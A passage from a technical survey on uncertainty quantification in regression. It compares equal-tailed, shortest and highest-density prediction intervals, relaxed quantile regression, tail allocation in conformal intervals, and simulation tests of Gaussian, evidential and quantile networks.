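Even when a model predicts every quantile of an outcome correctly, many different 90% intervals have the right coverage. An interval could leave out 5% of outcomes on each side, or 1% below and 9% above. The equal-tailed interval leaves out the same probability on each side, while the shortest interval is the narrowest single range with the stated coverage. A third option is the smallest set of values with that coverage, which may be in several pieces. All three are the same for Gaussian noise, so the choice only matters when the noise has another shape.

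### Three answers at the same coverage

The smallest set is called the highest density region. It contains every value whose density is above a threshold $t$,

$$R(x)=\{y:p(y\mid x)\ge t\},$$

with $t$ set so that the region has the stated probability. Any other set with the same probability has to give up some values above the threshold and replace them with values below it, which takes more length.

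The table shows the 90% intervals for the two running examples, with widths in brackets.

| Noise | Gaussian model | Equal-tailed | Shortest interval | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | −0.64 to 2.64 (3.29) | 0.05 to 3.00 (2.94) | 0 to 2.30 (2.30) | same as shortest |
| Peaks at −2 and 2 | −3.39 to 3.39 (6.78) | −2.64 to 2.64 (5.28) | same as equal-tailed | −2.82 to −1.18 and 1.18 to 2.82 (3.29) |

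The exponential density is highest at zero and falls from there, so the shortest 90% interval starts at zero and every outcome outside it lies above it. This interval is 22% narrower than the equal-tailed interval, but outcomes exceed its upper limit 10% of the time instead of 5%.

With two peaks, no single interval can avoid the gap at 90% coverage, and the equal-tailed interval is already the shortest.

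The gap is a bigger problem for the 50% interval. The 25% and 75% quantiles are at −2 and 2, so the equal-tailed interval runs from one peak to the other. It is perfectly calibrated, with 25% of outcomes on each side, but the middle half of its length contains only 2.3% of outcomes. Two shorter intervals, each 0.67 wide and centered on a peak, would together also cover 50%.

The shortest interval is unstable here. At 50% it is about 4 units wide, and sliding it sideways barely changes its coverage, since −3 to 1 also contains half the outcomes. At 49% it shrinks to 2.33 units around a single peak, and either peak works equally well.

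Whether a prediction set made of separate intervals is useful depends on the decision. For a drive over the level crossing that is closed on half of all trips, the smallest 90% set is roughly 17 to 23 minutes or 32 to 38 minutes. This set describes the drive time well, but someone deciding how much time to allow needs only an upper limit.

Such sets are also harder to learn. *Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026) notes that conditional densities are difficult to estimate and that, even with an estimate, the right threshold for each input is hard to find. However, in simulations where outcomes split into two branches, the sets in *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* (2025) followed the split and were smaller on average than sets built from quantile regression. The quantile regressions assumed quadratic or cubic curves, which may explain part of the difference.

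### The case for equal tails

The strongest reason to fix the probability on each side is that errors in the two directions often have different costs. If each minute of lateness costs a dispatcher 19 times as much as a minute of waiting, the plan with the lowest expected cost is the 95% quantile of the delay, because the cost is proportional to the pinball loss at that level. For the exponential delay, this quantile is 3.00, the upper end of the equal-tailed interval. The upper end of the shortest interval, 2.30, would minimize expected cost only if lateness cost nine times as much as waiting.

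Unequal tails can also be justified when misses on one side do more harm. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* gives the example of patients with high blood pressure after surgery, for whom a spike could cause a stroke. A clinician might accept 9% of readings below the interval to have only 1% above it. The paper's conformal method guarantees a chosen miss rate for each tail. The shortest interval does the opposite of what the clinician needs, because it puts most misses on the side with the longer tail, however harmful they are.

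Equal-tailed intervals also stay the same when computed on a different scale and converted back, because quantiles do, but shortest intervals can change. For the exponential delay, the shortest interval on a log scale converts back to 0.08 to 3.93, which is wider than the equal-tailed interval and 67% wider than the shortest interval on the original scale.

Equal-tailed intervals also have an advantage in training and evaluation. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, studied which types of interval have a loss function whose expected value is always lowest for the correct interval. Such losses exist for equal-tailed intervals, and the interval score is essentially the only one that treats both sides alike and doesn't depend on where zero is on the scale. For shortest intervals, no such loss exists for many practically relevant classes of distributions.

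An example from Brehmer and Gneiting shows why no loss function always favours the shortest 90% interval. Type A outcomes have a 90% chance of falling between 0 and 1, and type B outcomes have a 90% chance of falling between 0 and 2. Otherwise, both fall between 2 and 5. Outcomes are spread evenly within each range. The shortest 90% interval is therefore 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B. If even a few cases are type B, the interval from 0 to 1 covers less than 90% of outcomes, so the shortest 90% interval becomes 0 to 2. But expected loss changes gradually as the share of B grows, so a loss that favours 0 to 1 for pure A still favours it when there are very few Bs, even though that interval is then too short. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable loss exists for mixtures of Gaussians.

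They also consider the modal interval, which has the highest possible coverage for a fixed length. A company that offers one-hour delivery slots would want this kind. Counting how often outcomes fall inside the interval is enough to score it.

### The case for short intervals

If a miss is equally bad on either side, equal tails have no special merit and a narrower interval is more informative. Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, argue that this is often the case and that symmetric noise is rare in real data. They add that the ends of a shortest interval usually lie where outcomes are denser and are therefore easier to estimate. With 1,000 exponential outcomes, the standard error of the 90% quantile is 0.09, compared with 0.14 for the 95% quantile.

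Simultaneous quantile regression (SQR) learns all the quantiles, so it can produce short intervals by reporting the narrowest pair that are 90 percentage points apart. In the benchmark by Pouplin and colleagues, these intervals met the coverage target on only 5 of 12 datasets, while the intervals between SQR's 5% and 95% quantiles met it on 9.

Estimated quantiles contain errors, so a search for the narrowest pair tends to select pairs that are narrow because of those errors. Pouplin and colleagues saw a larger effect with a different network, designed to prevent quantiles from crossing. Choosing the narrowest pair instead of the symmetric one lowered coverage by 10 to 22 percentage points on eight of nine datasets. Coverage was often too low even with the symmetric pairs.

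### Relaxed Quantile Regression

Pouplin and colleagues propose learning the two ends of the interval together, without deciding in advance which quantiles they should be. The network outputs two numbers, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the loss depends on the product

$$\kappa=(y-m_1)(y-m_2),$$

which is negative exactly when the outcome is between them. For a target coverage $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_c=\begin{cases}c\,\kappa & \text{if }\kappa\ge0,\\ (1-c)\,|\kappa| & \text{if }\kappa<0.\end{cases}$$

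At $c=0.9$, outcomes outside the interval have nine times the weight of outcomes inside it.

To see what this loss leads to, take a single input with unlimited data and let $I$ be the event that $Y$ falls inside the interval. Setting the two derivatives of the expected loss to zero gives

$$c\,(E[Y]-m_2)=E[(Y-m_2)\mathbf 1_I],\qquad c\,(E[Y]-m_1)=E[(Y-m_1)\mathbf 1_I].$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $P(I)=c$. This coverage theorem holds for noise of any shape with a finite variance. Pouplin and colleagues also state that a model fitted to a finite sample has the right coverage on average. In their proof, they treat the fitted limits as independent of the training outcomes, so the proof does not rule out the overfitting that Bai and colleagues found in quantile networks.

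Infinitely many intervals have the required coverage, but the equations also imply that the outcomes inside the interval have the same mean as all outcomes, $E[Y\mid I]=E[Y]$. Under skewed noise, this shifts the interval towards the long tail, because a few distant misses on that side must balance many nearby misses on the other. For the exponential noise, the interval runs from 0.08 to 3.93, with 8% of outcomes below it and 2% above. By coincidence, this is also the interval from the log scale. Its width is 3.85, which is wider than the Gaussian interval.

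Pouplin and colleagues therefore add a penalty on width, $\lambda(m_2-m_1)^2/2$. The penalty lowers coverage by $2\lambda$, so they raise the target in the loss from $c$ to $c+2\lambda$ to compensate. A little algebra shows what the two changes do together:

$$\mathcal L_{c+2\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{2}(m_2-m_1)^2=\mathcal L_c+2\lambda\left(y-\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The width terms cancel, leaving a squared error for the midpoint of the interval, which pulls the midpoint towards the mean. This usually shortens the interval under skewed noise, but doesn't necessarily give the shortest one.

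| $\lambda$ | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 to 3.93 | 3.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 2.98 | 2.93 |
| 0.76 | 0 to 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1 | −0.07 to 2.30 | 2.37 |
| 10 | −0.28 to 2.30 | 2.58 |

As $\lambda$ grows further, the interval approaches one of width 2.61 centred on the mean. The best $\lambda$ depends on the noise, so the modeller must choose it using validation data. For the noise with peaks at −2 and 2, the interval's midpoint is already at the mean, so the method returns −2.64 to 2.64 for any $\lambda$.

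### How well it works

Pouplin and colleagues first tested the method on noise from a truncated Gaussian, which is skewed, with a target of 80%.

| Method | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 80% | 1.61 |
| Relaxed, no penalty | 80% | 1.72 |
| Relaxed, with penalty | 81% | 1.50 |

This agrees with the theory, including the extra width without the penalty. Under symmetric Gaussian noise, all three methods gave the same width.

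The benchmark used 12 real datasets, with a coverage target of 90% and ten runs per dataset. A method met the target if its coverage was within 2.5 percentage points of 90%, allowing for sampling error. Several methods could tie for the narrowest intervals. Interval regression is an earlier method that trains directly on coverage and width.

| Method | Met coverage target | Mean coverage error (points) | Narrowest or tied |
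|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, with penalty | 12 of 12 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Quantile regression | 12 of 12 | 1.45 | 8 |
| SQR, symmetric pair | 9 of 12 | 2.50 | 0 |
| SQR, narrowest pair | 5 of 12 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Interval regression | 11 of 12 | 2.88 | 0 |

The benchmark is better evidence for the relaxed method's coverage than for the narrowness of its intervals. Its advantage over ordinary quantile regression is small. The relaxed method's intervals were clearly narrower on four datasets and quantile regression's on three, with five ties. On three of those four, the relaxed method also covered two to three percentage points less, which explains some of the difference in width. At a 30% coverage target, quantile regression had narrower intervals on eight of nine datasets, although it covered less than 24% on two of them.

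A second version of the method replaces the width penalty with a penalty on the correlation between an interval's width and whether it contains the outcome. This correlation is zero if coverage is right at every input. It was 25% to 89% lower than for quantile regression under the same penalty on eight of nine datasets, and 46% higher on the ninth. Pouplin and colleagues note that better conditional coverage usually requires wider intervals, so a user may have to choose between better conditional coverage and narrower intervals.

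The product in the loss also makes the method sensitive to outliers, as Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024) point out in *Tube Loss*. Unlike a quantile, the relaxed interval depends on the mean, so one wrongly recorded outcome can move it. Anand and colleagues also found that outliers can make the two limits cross. If the limits swap places as an input changes, the interval must shrink to zero width in between, so coverage fails near that point, although Pouplin and colleagues regard crossing as harmless because either output can serve as the upper limit. Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, had to add a penalty against crossing when they applied the loss to networks that predict values on a graph, and the intervals still varied too little between cases.

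*Tube Loss* offers an alternative, with a setting that shifts the interval up or down towards the densest outcomes. The user has to tune this setting, and a single value won't suit every input if the direction of skew varies across the dataset.

### One division of misses for all cases

Choosing the narrowest pair of limits separately for every case is very prone to error. A more cautious approach is to choose one division of the misses, between those below and those above the interval, for the whole dataset. *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (Wang, 2026) analyses this approach, which tries various divisions, picks the one with the lowest average width on separate data, and then adjusts each limit on further held-out data.

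The possible saving depends on how heavy the tails are. In a heavy upper tail with index $\xi$, the value that a share $p$ of outcomes exceed grows like $p^{-\xi}$ as $p$ becomes small. If a share $s$ of the misses is above the interval, its length is therefore roughly proportional to

$$s^{-\xi}+\gamma(1-s)^{-\xi},$$

where $\gamma$ is the scale of the lower tail relative to the upper one. If the lower tail is negligible, the best choice is to put nearly all misses above, and the equal-tailed interval is $2^\xi$ times as long as necessary. For $\xi=1$ that is twice as long. Exponential noise has a lighter tail, so the saving levels off at $\log 2$, or 0.69, and becomes less important at high coverage. The equal-tailed interval is 28% longer than the shortest at 90% coverage but 15% longer at 99%.

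If both tails are heavy, dividing the misses unequally between them can shorten the interval only slightly but can lengthen it greatly. With $\xi=1$ and a lower tail twice the scale of the upper one, the shortest interval has 41% of misses above it, and the equal-tailed interval is only 3% longer. In Wang's simulation of this case at 99% coverage, putting nearly all misses above made the typical interval more than 400 times as long as the equal-tailed one.

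Wang also tested the approach by predicting the total claim on each of 24,944 French motor insurance policies with claims and the final area burned by each of 72,685 American wildfires from 2020. The intervals had a 95% target.

| Data and method | Below | Above | Coverage | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, equal tails | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95.0% | 1 |
| Claims, chosen division | 0.02% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.61 |
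| Wildfires, equal tails | 0.4% | 1.9% | 97.7% | 1 |
| Wildfires, chosen division | 0% | 4.6% | 95.4% | 0.42 |

The intervals for insurance claims become shorter with almost identical coverage. For wildfires, part of the reduction in length comes from removing excess coverage. In both cases, practically every miss is now a claim or a fire larger than the upper limit. If an insurer set reserves at that limit, claims would exceed them about twice as often as with an equal-tailed interval.

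A single division works poorly when groups have opposite skew. In the earlier example, half the inputs have exponential noise and the other half have its mirror image. The table shows the widths of 90% intervals with exact quantiles.

| Misses below and above | Width, right-skewed half | Width, left-skewed half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% for everyone | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 1% and 9% for everyone | 2.40 | 4.51 |
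| 0% and 10% for everyone | 2.30 | unlimited |
| Chosen separately for each half | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Equal tails are the best single choice here, although each half has a better choice of its own. Wang proves a similar result for heavy tails. If one group has a dominant upper tail and another a dominant lower tail with the same index $\xi$, then at high coverage any shared way of dividing the misses between the two tails gives at least one group intervals at least about $2^\xi$ times as long as necessary. Equal tails achieve this minimum. In a simulation with $\xi=1$ and 99% coverage, the worse-off group's intervals were about twice the shortest possible length with equal tails, and a median of 279 times that length when nearly all misses fell above the interval.

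Choosing the division separately for each group brought the ratio close to one. This requires knowing which cases are skewed in which direction and having enough held-out data in each group to adjust its limits.

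## Experiments in which the noise is known

The calculations so far mostly assumed that the model had learned the mean and variance, or the quantiles, exactly. Trained networks only approximate them. Researchers can measure the error on simulated data, because they choose the noise distribution and so know the true values at every input.

### What a simulation can check

On real data, measuring a 5% miss rate at one particular input with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 outcomes that share that input. In a simulation it need not take any. If the noise gives the outcome a cumulative distribution $F(\cdot\mid x)$ and the model predicts an interval from $l(x)$ to $u(x)$, the miss rates at that input are

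$$P(\text{below})=F(l(x)\mid x),\qquad P(\text{above})=1-F(u(x)\mid x).$$

If $F$ has no convenient formula, coverage can be estimated from random draws instead. *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* (2025) estimates coverage at each of 2,000 test inputs from 5,000 simulated outcomes, and repeats this with 500 training sets, which helps distinguish systematic errors from those due to chance in one training set.

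Many studies instead report the distance between the predicted and the true quantile. This is harder to interpret, because the same distance changes coverage more where outcomes are dense. For example, if delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, a predicted 5% quantile that is one minute too high has 14% of delays below it rather than 5%, while a predicted 95% quantile that is one minute too low has only 5.5% of delays above it rather than 5%.

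Simulations also tend to be easier than real problems. They often have one or two inputs and plenty of data, so they are a poor test for the overfitting that Bai and colleagues found in quantile networks.

### Evidential quantile regression

Ordinary evidential regression predicts a Student-t distribution, which can't be skewed. *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Hüttel, Rodrigues and Pereira, 2023) keeps the single network with four outputs but uses them to predict a quantile.

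Their starting point is the asymmetric Laplace distribution, the likelihood that corresponds to the pinball loss. One can generate an outcome from this distribution in two steps. The first draws a positive number $z$ from an exponential distribution with mean $\sigma$. The second draws the outcome from a Gaussian that depends on $z$:

$$y\sim\mathcal N(\mu+a z,\; b\,\sigma z),\qquad a=\frac{1-2\tau}{\tau(1-\tau)},\qquad b=\frac{2}{\tau(1-\tau)},$$

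where $\mu$ is the quantile at level $\tau$. Because the second step is Gaussian, the evidential construction carries over. The network outputs $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a distribution over the unknown $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $\gamma$ is the predicted quantile. Each further quantile takes another four outputs.

To obtain a formula they can train on, Hüttel and colleagues replace $z$ with its estimated mean, $\bar z=\beta/(\alpha-1)$. The predicted distribution is then a Student-t centred on $\gamma+a\bar z$. They also change the evidence penalty, so that it uses the pinball loss instead of the absolute error:

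$$\lambda\,\rho_\tau(y,\gamma)\left(2\nu+\alpha+\frac1\beta\right).$$

Replacing $z$ makes the predicted quantile ambiguous. The network has four outputs but a Student-t has only three parameters, and in the original method this affected only the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. With $z$ replaced, it also affects the quantile. At the 95% level $a$ is about −18.9, so $\gamma=3.00$ with $\bar z=0.106$ and $\gamma=2.00$ with $\bar z=0.053$ both put the centre at 1.00. The network can adjust $\nu$ to keep the scale the same, and the two predictions then have the same likelihood for every outcome, so only the penalty pushes the network towards the correct quantile.

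An experiment in the appendix fits this explanation. As Hüttel and colleagues weakened the penalty, the predicted quantiles moved towards the mean. A stronger penalty gave better quantiles but inflated the uncertainty estimates. The method therefore doesn't have the full guarantee of the pinball loss, and its accuracy depends on $\lambda$. They call tuning $\lambda$ one of the biggest drawbacks of evidential learning.

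### Four kinds of noise

The main test used the curve $y=x^3$ plus Gaussian, exponential, gamma or Laplace noise whose spread grew with $|x|$. The exponential noise, for example, had a mean of $4|x|+0.2$. Each model trained on 5,000 cases, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

The table shows the mean absolute distance from the true 5% and 95% quantiles. The "exact Gaussian" column, which is not from the paper, shows the error of a Gaussian with exactly the right mean and variance at every input, assuming inputs are spread evenly from −4 to 4.

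| Noise | Exact Gaussian | Gaussian evidential model | Evidential quantile model | Quantile ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 and 0 | 3.93 and 4.08 | 3.39 and 3.04 | 3.62 and 3.06 |
| Exponential | 5.7 and 2.9 | 25.17 and 14.02 | 3.71 and 3.34 | 3.11 and 4.07 |
| Gamma | 2.7 and 2.0 | 4.28 and 10.34 | 2.89 and 4.64 | 3.05 and 5.16 |
| Laplace | 0.2 and 0.2 | 9.08 and 6.81 | 4.47 and 3.74 | 4.54 and 4.21 |

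Under Gaussian noise, the two evidential models had fairly similar errors. Under exponential noise, the Gaussian version's error was almost seven times the other model's at the 5% quantile and four times at the 95% quantile. The Gaussian version's error varied a lot between runs (two standard deviations were 9.72 and 9.10), but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

The paper calls the last method a deep ensemble, but its members minimised the asymmetric Laplace loss, which makes them quantile models. The results in the table therefore don't apply to the Gaussian ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. They show that an ordinary ensemble of quantile networks was about as accurate as the evidential version. The advantage of the evidential version is speed. On nine real datasets, the ensemble had a similar pinball loss but took 3.3 to 4.3 times as long to make predictions.

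The wrong shape alone can't explain the Gaussian evidential model's large errors. Under exponential noise, an exact Gaussian would be off by 5.7 at the 5% quantile, but the model was off by 25.17. Laplace noise shows this even more clearly. Its 5% and 95% quantiles are almost the same as those of a Gaussian with equal variance, yet the model's errors there were 9.08 and 6.81.

The model's intervals under exponential noise were probably much too wide. A Gaussian centred slightly below the true mean, with 2.3 times the true standard deviation, would have errors of 25 and 14 at the outer quantiles. Its errors at the 25% and 75% quantiles would be about 8, compared with 9.90 and 5.59 in the experiment. If the model learned roughly this distribution, its 90% intervals covered about 99% of outcomes, and only 1% exceeded the upper limit. Theory predicts the opposite failure for an accurate Gaussian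 model, with too many outcomes above the upper limit. The cause may be too strong an evidence penalty, which inflates uncertainty. The excess width was far smaller under Gaussian noise, so the skew may have contributed indirectly by disrupting training.

The evidential quantile model's results also look better in these units than they would as coverage. Its average error under exponential noise was similar for both quantiles, 3.71 and 3.34, or about 0.4 times the average scale of the noise. If the error were the same multiple of the scale at every input, then depending on its direction, between 3.3% and 7.5% of outcomes would fall above the predicted 95% quantile, and between 0% and 40% would fall below the predicted 5% quantile.

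The experiment is good evidence that this quantile model came closer to the true quantiles than this Gaussian evidential model did. It doesn't measure how much coverage a model loses by assuming a Gaussian shape.

Hüttel and colleagues also tested the separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, using exponential noise that was strongest near $x=0$. The epistemic estimate stayed low where there was training data and rose outside that range, as it should. As with the original method, this supports using the estimate to flag unfamiliar inputs but not taking its size literally.

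### Gaussian noise as a control

*DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) tested ensembles and evidential regression with noise that was purely Gaussian and equally strong at every input. If the shape of the noise caused every failure, both methods would do well under these conditions.

The researchers used two prediction tasks. In one, the outcome was a point on a straight line, and in the other it was the sum of the pixel values in a simulated 32-by-32-pixel galaxy image. Outcomes ranged from 0 to 2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The researchers added noise to the outcome in half the experiments. In the other half, they added it to the input and calculated how much uncertainty it should cause in the outcome. This made 12 experiments for each method.

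The ensemble had ten Gaussian networks, trained with a modified loss that gives more weight to cases with high predicted variance. The evidential model already included the changes that Meinert and colleagues proposed, with the width of the Student-t as its noise estimate.

Both methods predicted more noise when the data contained more noise. But by the researchers' criterion, the ensemble was calibrated in only 7 of the 12 experiments and the evidential model in 2. The evidential model mostly overestimated the lowest noise level and underestimated the higher ones.

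These counts don't show how large the errors were. A method passed if its average noise estimate differed from the true value by no more than the standard deviation of its estimates across the test cases. A method could therefore fail with a small error if its estimates were nearly constant, or pass with a large one if they varied widely.

The reference value is also questionable for noisy images, where both methods did worst. Nevin and colleagues calculated the expected uncertainty as if the network simply added up the noisy pixels, but a network that has learned what the galaxies look like can filter out some of that noise. At the highest noise level, the expected variance was 0.01, but the mean squared error on validation data was only 0.0047 for the ensemble and 0.0042 for the evidential model. A predicted standard deviation of 0.069 would have matched the ensemble's errors, but it would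 have looked too low next to the reference value of 0.1.

The reverse happened on images with the weakest noise added to the outcome. The ensemble's mean squared error was 0.0006, six times the noise variance. A Gaussian model's noise estimate includes the model's own errors, so an overestimate is expected here.

Neither objection explains why the evidential model failed at all but the lowest noise level on straight lines with noise added to the outcome, where it had 90,000 training cases. The study didn't cover non-Gaussian noise, so we can't tell from it how much worse either method would become under such noise.

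*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, a physics study, had better results with evidential regression. It added artificial noise of known size to part of its data. It set $\nu=2\alpha$, the remedy described earlier, and dropped the extra regularisation term because the version with it did significantly worse. The noise estimates were well calibrated at all three noise sizes. The model still blurred the edges of the noisy region when the noise was weakest, and had trouble estimating the amount of noise when the region was narrow. Some of the failures of evidential regression may therefore come from how the outputs and regularisation term are set up, which can be fixed without changing the likelihood.

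Gaps in the training data can worsen NLL more than a wrong assumption about the shape of the noise. In one dataset of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, the noise was Gaussian, but the training data had no inputs between 0.35 and 0.65. On test data that included the gap, the ensemble's NLL was 36.4, compared with −1.59 for the true distribution. The ensemble's NLL on their two-branch data was 0.81. An energy-based model, which can represent noise of any shape, still scored 31.2 on the data with the gap, so that ability helped little here.

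### An ensemble on two branches

The two-branch data, $0.5\pm\cos(2\pi x)$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 around each branch, is a cleaner test of distributional shape. With 100,000 training cases, the ensemble had enough data to learn the mean and variance well.

| Two-branch data | Ranking error | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian ensemble | 0.007 | 0.0229 | 0.81 |
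| Energy-based model | 0.582 | 0.0018 | −0.65 |
| True distribution | 0.518 | 0.0001 | −0.79 |

A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance at every input would have an expected NLL of about 0.78. The ensemble's 0.81 is close to that limit, so nearly all of its shortfall comes from the Gaussian shape rather than poor training. The Gaussian evidential model of Hüttel and colleagues was much further from its own limit.

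The ranking error measures whether cases with high predicted uncertainty also have large errors. To calculate it, one removes cases from most to least uncertain and compares how quickly the average error falls with how quickly it would fall if the cases with the largest errors were removed first. A perfect score is zero. The ensemble scored far better than the true distribution.

This is because the ensemble always predicts a value near the midpoint, 0.5. The size of its error and the standard deviation it learns are then both almost exactly $|\cos(2\pi x)|$. Predicting the size of each error but not its direction might be useful for a robot that only has to decide when to slow down. But nearly every outcome lies about one standard deviation from the predicted mean, so a 50% interval would contain almost no outcomes and an 80% interval almost all of them.

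The energy-based model learned both branches. It scores every combination of input and outcome, then rescales the scores at each input into a probability density that integrates to one. The rescaling takes extra computation. When the noise was Gaussian, the model's flexibility brought no benefit, and the ensemble's NLL was slightly better whether the spread of the noise was constant (−0.88 against −0.86) or changing (−0.11 against −0.10).

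Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues mainly studied the measures themselves, calculating four of them on test sets of 8 to 65,536 cases with changing spread. Calibration error was the most stable, and all four had settled by about 1,000 cases. Spearman's rank correlation, another way to compare uncertainties with errors, shrank towards zero as the test set grew, so they advise against it. They recommend calibration error, although, as described earlier, it averages over inputs and can hide opposite faults.

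### Matching the overall shape is not enough

In *Beyond the Mean*, Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues (2026) tried to recover two peaks with a network that outputs one number per input rather than a distribution. Its loss combines the squared error with a term that compares the distribution of predictions in each batch with the distribution of outcomes.

In one simulated dataset, $y$ is drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, and $x$ is $y^2$ plus noise. A model that predicts $y$ from $x$ then has two equally good answers, $\sqrt x$ and $-\sqrt x$. Squared error alone is lowest when the model predicts zero for every input. In such cases a network predicts a value between the peaks of the distribution, as in the two-peaked illustration in *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression*.

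The new loss reduced a measure of the difference between predicted and actual distributions by 45% on complex two-peaked datasets, but this measure pools all inputs. A network with one output can't represent two possible answers at a given $x$. At best it can return one answer for some cases and the other for the rest. The pooled histogram then has two peaks, but the network can still be wrong half the time.

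The simulated data also contained a second input of pure random noise, to imitate an irrelevant feature. A network could lower its loss by using this input like a coin toss to choose between the two answers. It is unclear whether the trained networks did this, but doing so would improve their score. Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues did not measure interval coverage, and their method doesn't produce intervals.

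### Learning any shape from samples

Random inputs are more useful when a model draws many of them for the same case. Kelen, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression*, trained networks to generate samples from the outcome's distribution. The first part of the network processes the input once. The second part combines the result with fresh random numbers, so each repetition produces a different simulated outcome $\hat y_i$. For $n$ samples and an observed outcome $y$, the loss is

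$$\frac1n\sum_{i}|y-\hat y_i|-\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\hat y_i-\hat y_j| .$$

This is an unbiased estimate of CRPS. The first term increases as the samples move away from the observed outcome, and the second lowers the estimate when the samples are spread out. Without the second term, minimizing the estimate would put all samples at the median. A common version of the formula has $2n^2$ in the denominator, which makes the second term too small, by half with two samples and by 1% with 100.

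CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so in principle this method has the same target as simultaneous quantile regression (SQR). Its extra inputs are random numbers instead of a quantile level.

The two methods also share some weaknesses. Kelen and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn smooth functions, which can blur the learned distribution, and rarely sample unlikely outcomes during training. To reduce both problems, they let the network weight its samples and gave it several output heads, each covering part of the distribution.

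The researchers used a picture of the Mona Lisa to test whether the networks could learn distributions with complicated shapes. The row number was the input and the column number was the outcome, and brighter pixels were more likely to be drawn. Each of the 500 rows therefore had its own distribution, and many of these distributions were lopsided or had several peaks. The networks were trained on 5,000 random draws per row, each given only as a pair of row and column numbers.

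A mixture density network with 100 Gaussian components learned quickly, but its picture was still too smooth after 2,000 passes through the data. The simplest sampling networks also missed much of the detail. Networks with several heads captured the detail, but their pictures had visible seams where one head took over from another. Overlapping the heads removed the seams.

In a second test, the networks had to output pairs $(x,y)$ with $x^2+y^2=z^2$ for a given $z$, so the correct distribution was a circle. The sampling networks reproduced the circle more cleanly than mixture density networks with 10 or 100 components.

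The experiments show that a network can learn very irregular noise when it has 2.5 million training cases and a single input. The evidence consists of pictures, and the network was compared only with mixture density networks. Because the experiments don't report coverage or include a Gaussian, evidential or quantile baseline, they can't show how much better the intervals would be.

Kelen and colleagues measured calibration only on real datasets, nine in total. An ensemble of five sampling networks was well calibrated on seven and predicted too wide a spread on the other two. Its average NLL was lower than that of a Gaussian ensemble on all nine, though on some the difference was within the margin of error. The largest difference was on a protein dataset, where the sampling ensemble scored 2.05 and the Gaussian ensemble 2.66. Computing the NLL of the sampling ensemble required the extra step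 of estimating a density from its samples.

Kelen and colleagues left evidential regression out of the benchmark because of a problem in the code of Amini and colleagues. They report that the code evaluated each model on the test data throughout training and kept the best NLL it reached. All the methods in that comparison had the same advantage, but this favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. Evidential regression did worse when Kelen and colleagues used a separate validation set in their own trials, although they note that their settings may have been poor. The earlier finding that evidential regression matched or beat deep ensembles on NLL is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

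### The missing test of both tails

Some recent simulations report coverage, but only for the interval as a whole. *Variational bagging* (2025) trained networks that assumed Gaussian errors on data with Laplace or Student-t noise. Without the correction proposed in the paper, their 95% intervals covered about 93% of outcomes. For Laplace noise, the 95% interval of a Gaussian with the right mean and variance would cover 93.7%, so the wrong shape could account for most of that shortfall. Both kinds of noise are symmetric, so the experiment doesn't test whether misses are balanced between the two tails when noise is skewed.

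*Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison, with Gaussian, Student-t and quantile networks all trained on data from a straight line with outliers and noise of changing spread. The Gaussian and Student-t networks each covered 95% of outcomes, slightly more than the quantile network. The paper reports that the quantile network's median coverage was adequate, but its lowest coverage fell short of the target for every network size tested. This fits the tendency of quantile networks to cover too few outcomes on new data. The paper gives no separate figures for outcomes above and below the intervals, and it includes neither a deep ensemble nor evidential regression.

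Other simulations use suitable noise but don't measure how often the true value falls above or below the interval. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses data with two branches, which have probabilities of 30% and 70%. A Gaussian interval's misses could easily be one-sided here, but the paper evaluates the estimated mean, spread and branch probabilities instead of the intervals. The truncated-Gaussian test by Pouplin and colleagues used skewed noise and quantile methods, but reported only total coverage and width.

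No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained Gaussian ensembles, evidential models and quantile networks on the same known noise and reported the coverage of each tail. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. With exponential noise, for instance, a 90% interval from an accurate Gaussian ensemble should have no misses below it and about 7% above, while one from quantile regression should have 5% on each side. If the Gaussian intervals were far too wide, as they seem to have been in the evidential test by Hüttel and colleagues, misses above would also be rare. Counting the misses on each side would distinguish these cases, which total coverage and distance from the true quantiles can't reliably do.

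## Comparisons on real data

In the most direct comparison on real data, a Gaussian model's calibration error was two to four times that of quantile regression. The outcome distributions had several peaks or a long tail, which should favour quantile regression. Other studies found smaller or less consistent differences, and in one of them a quantile network missed most of the outcomes it should have covered.

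### Video watch times and rides

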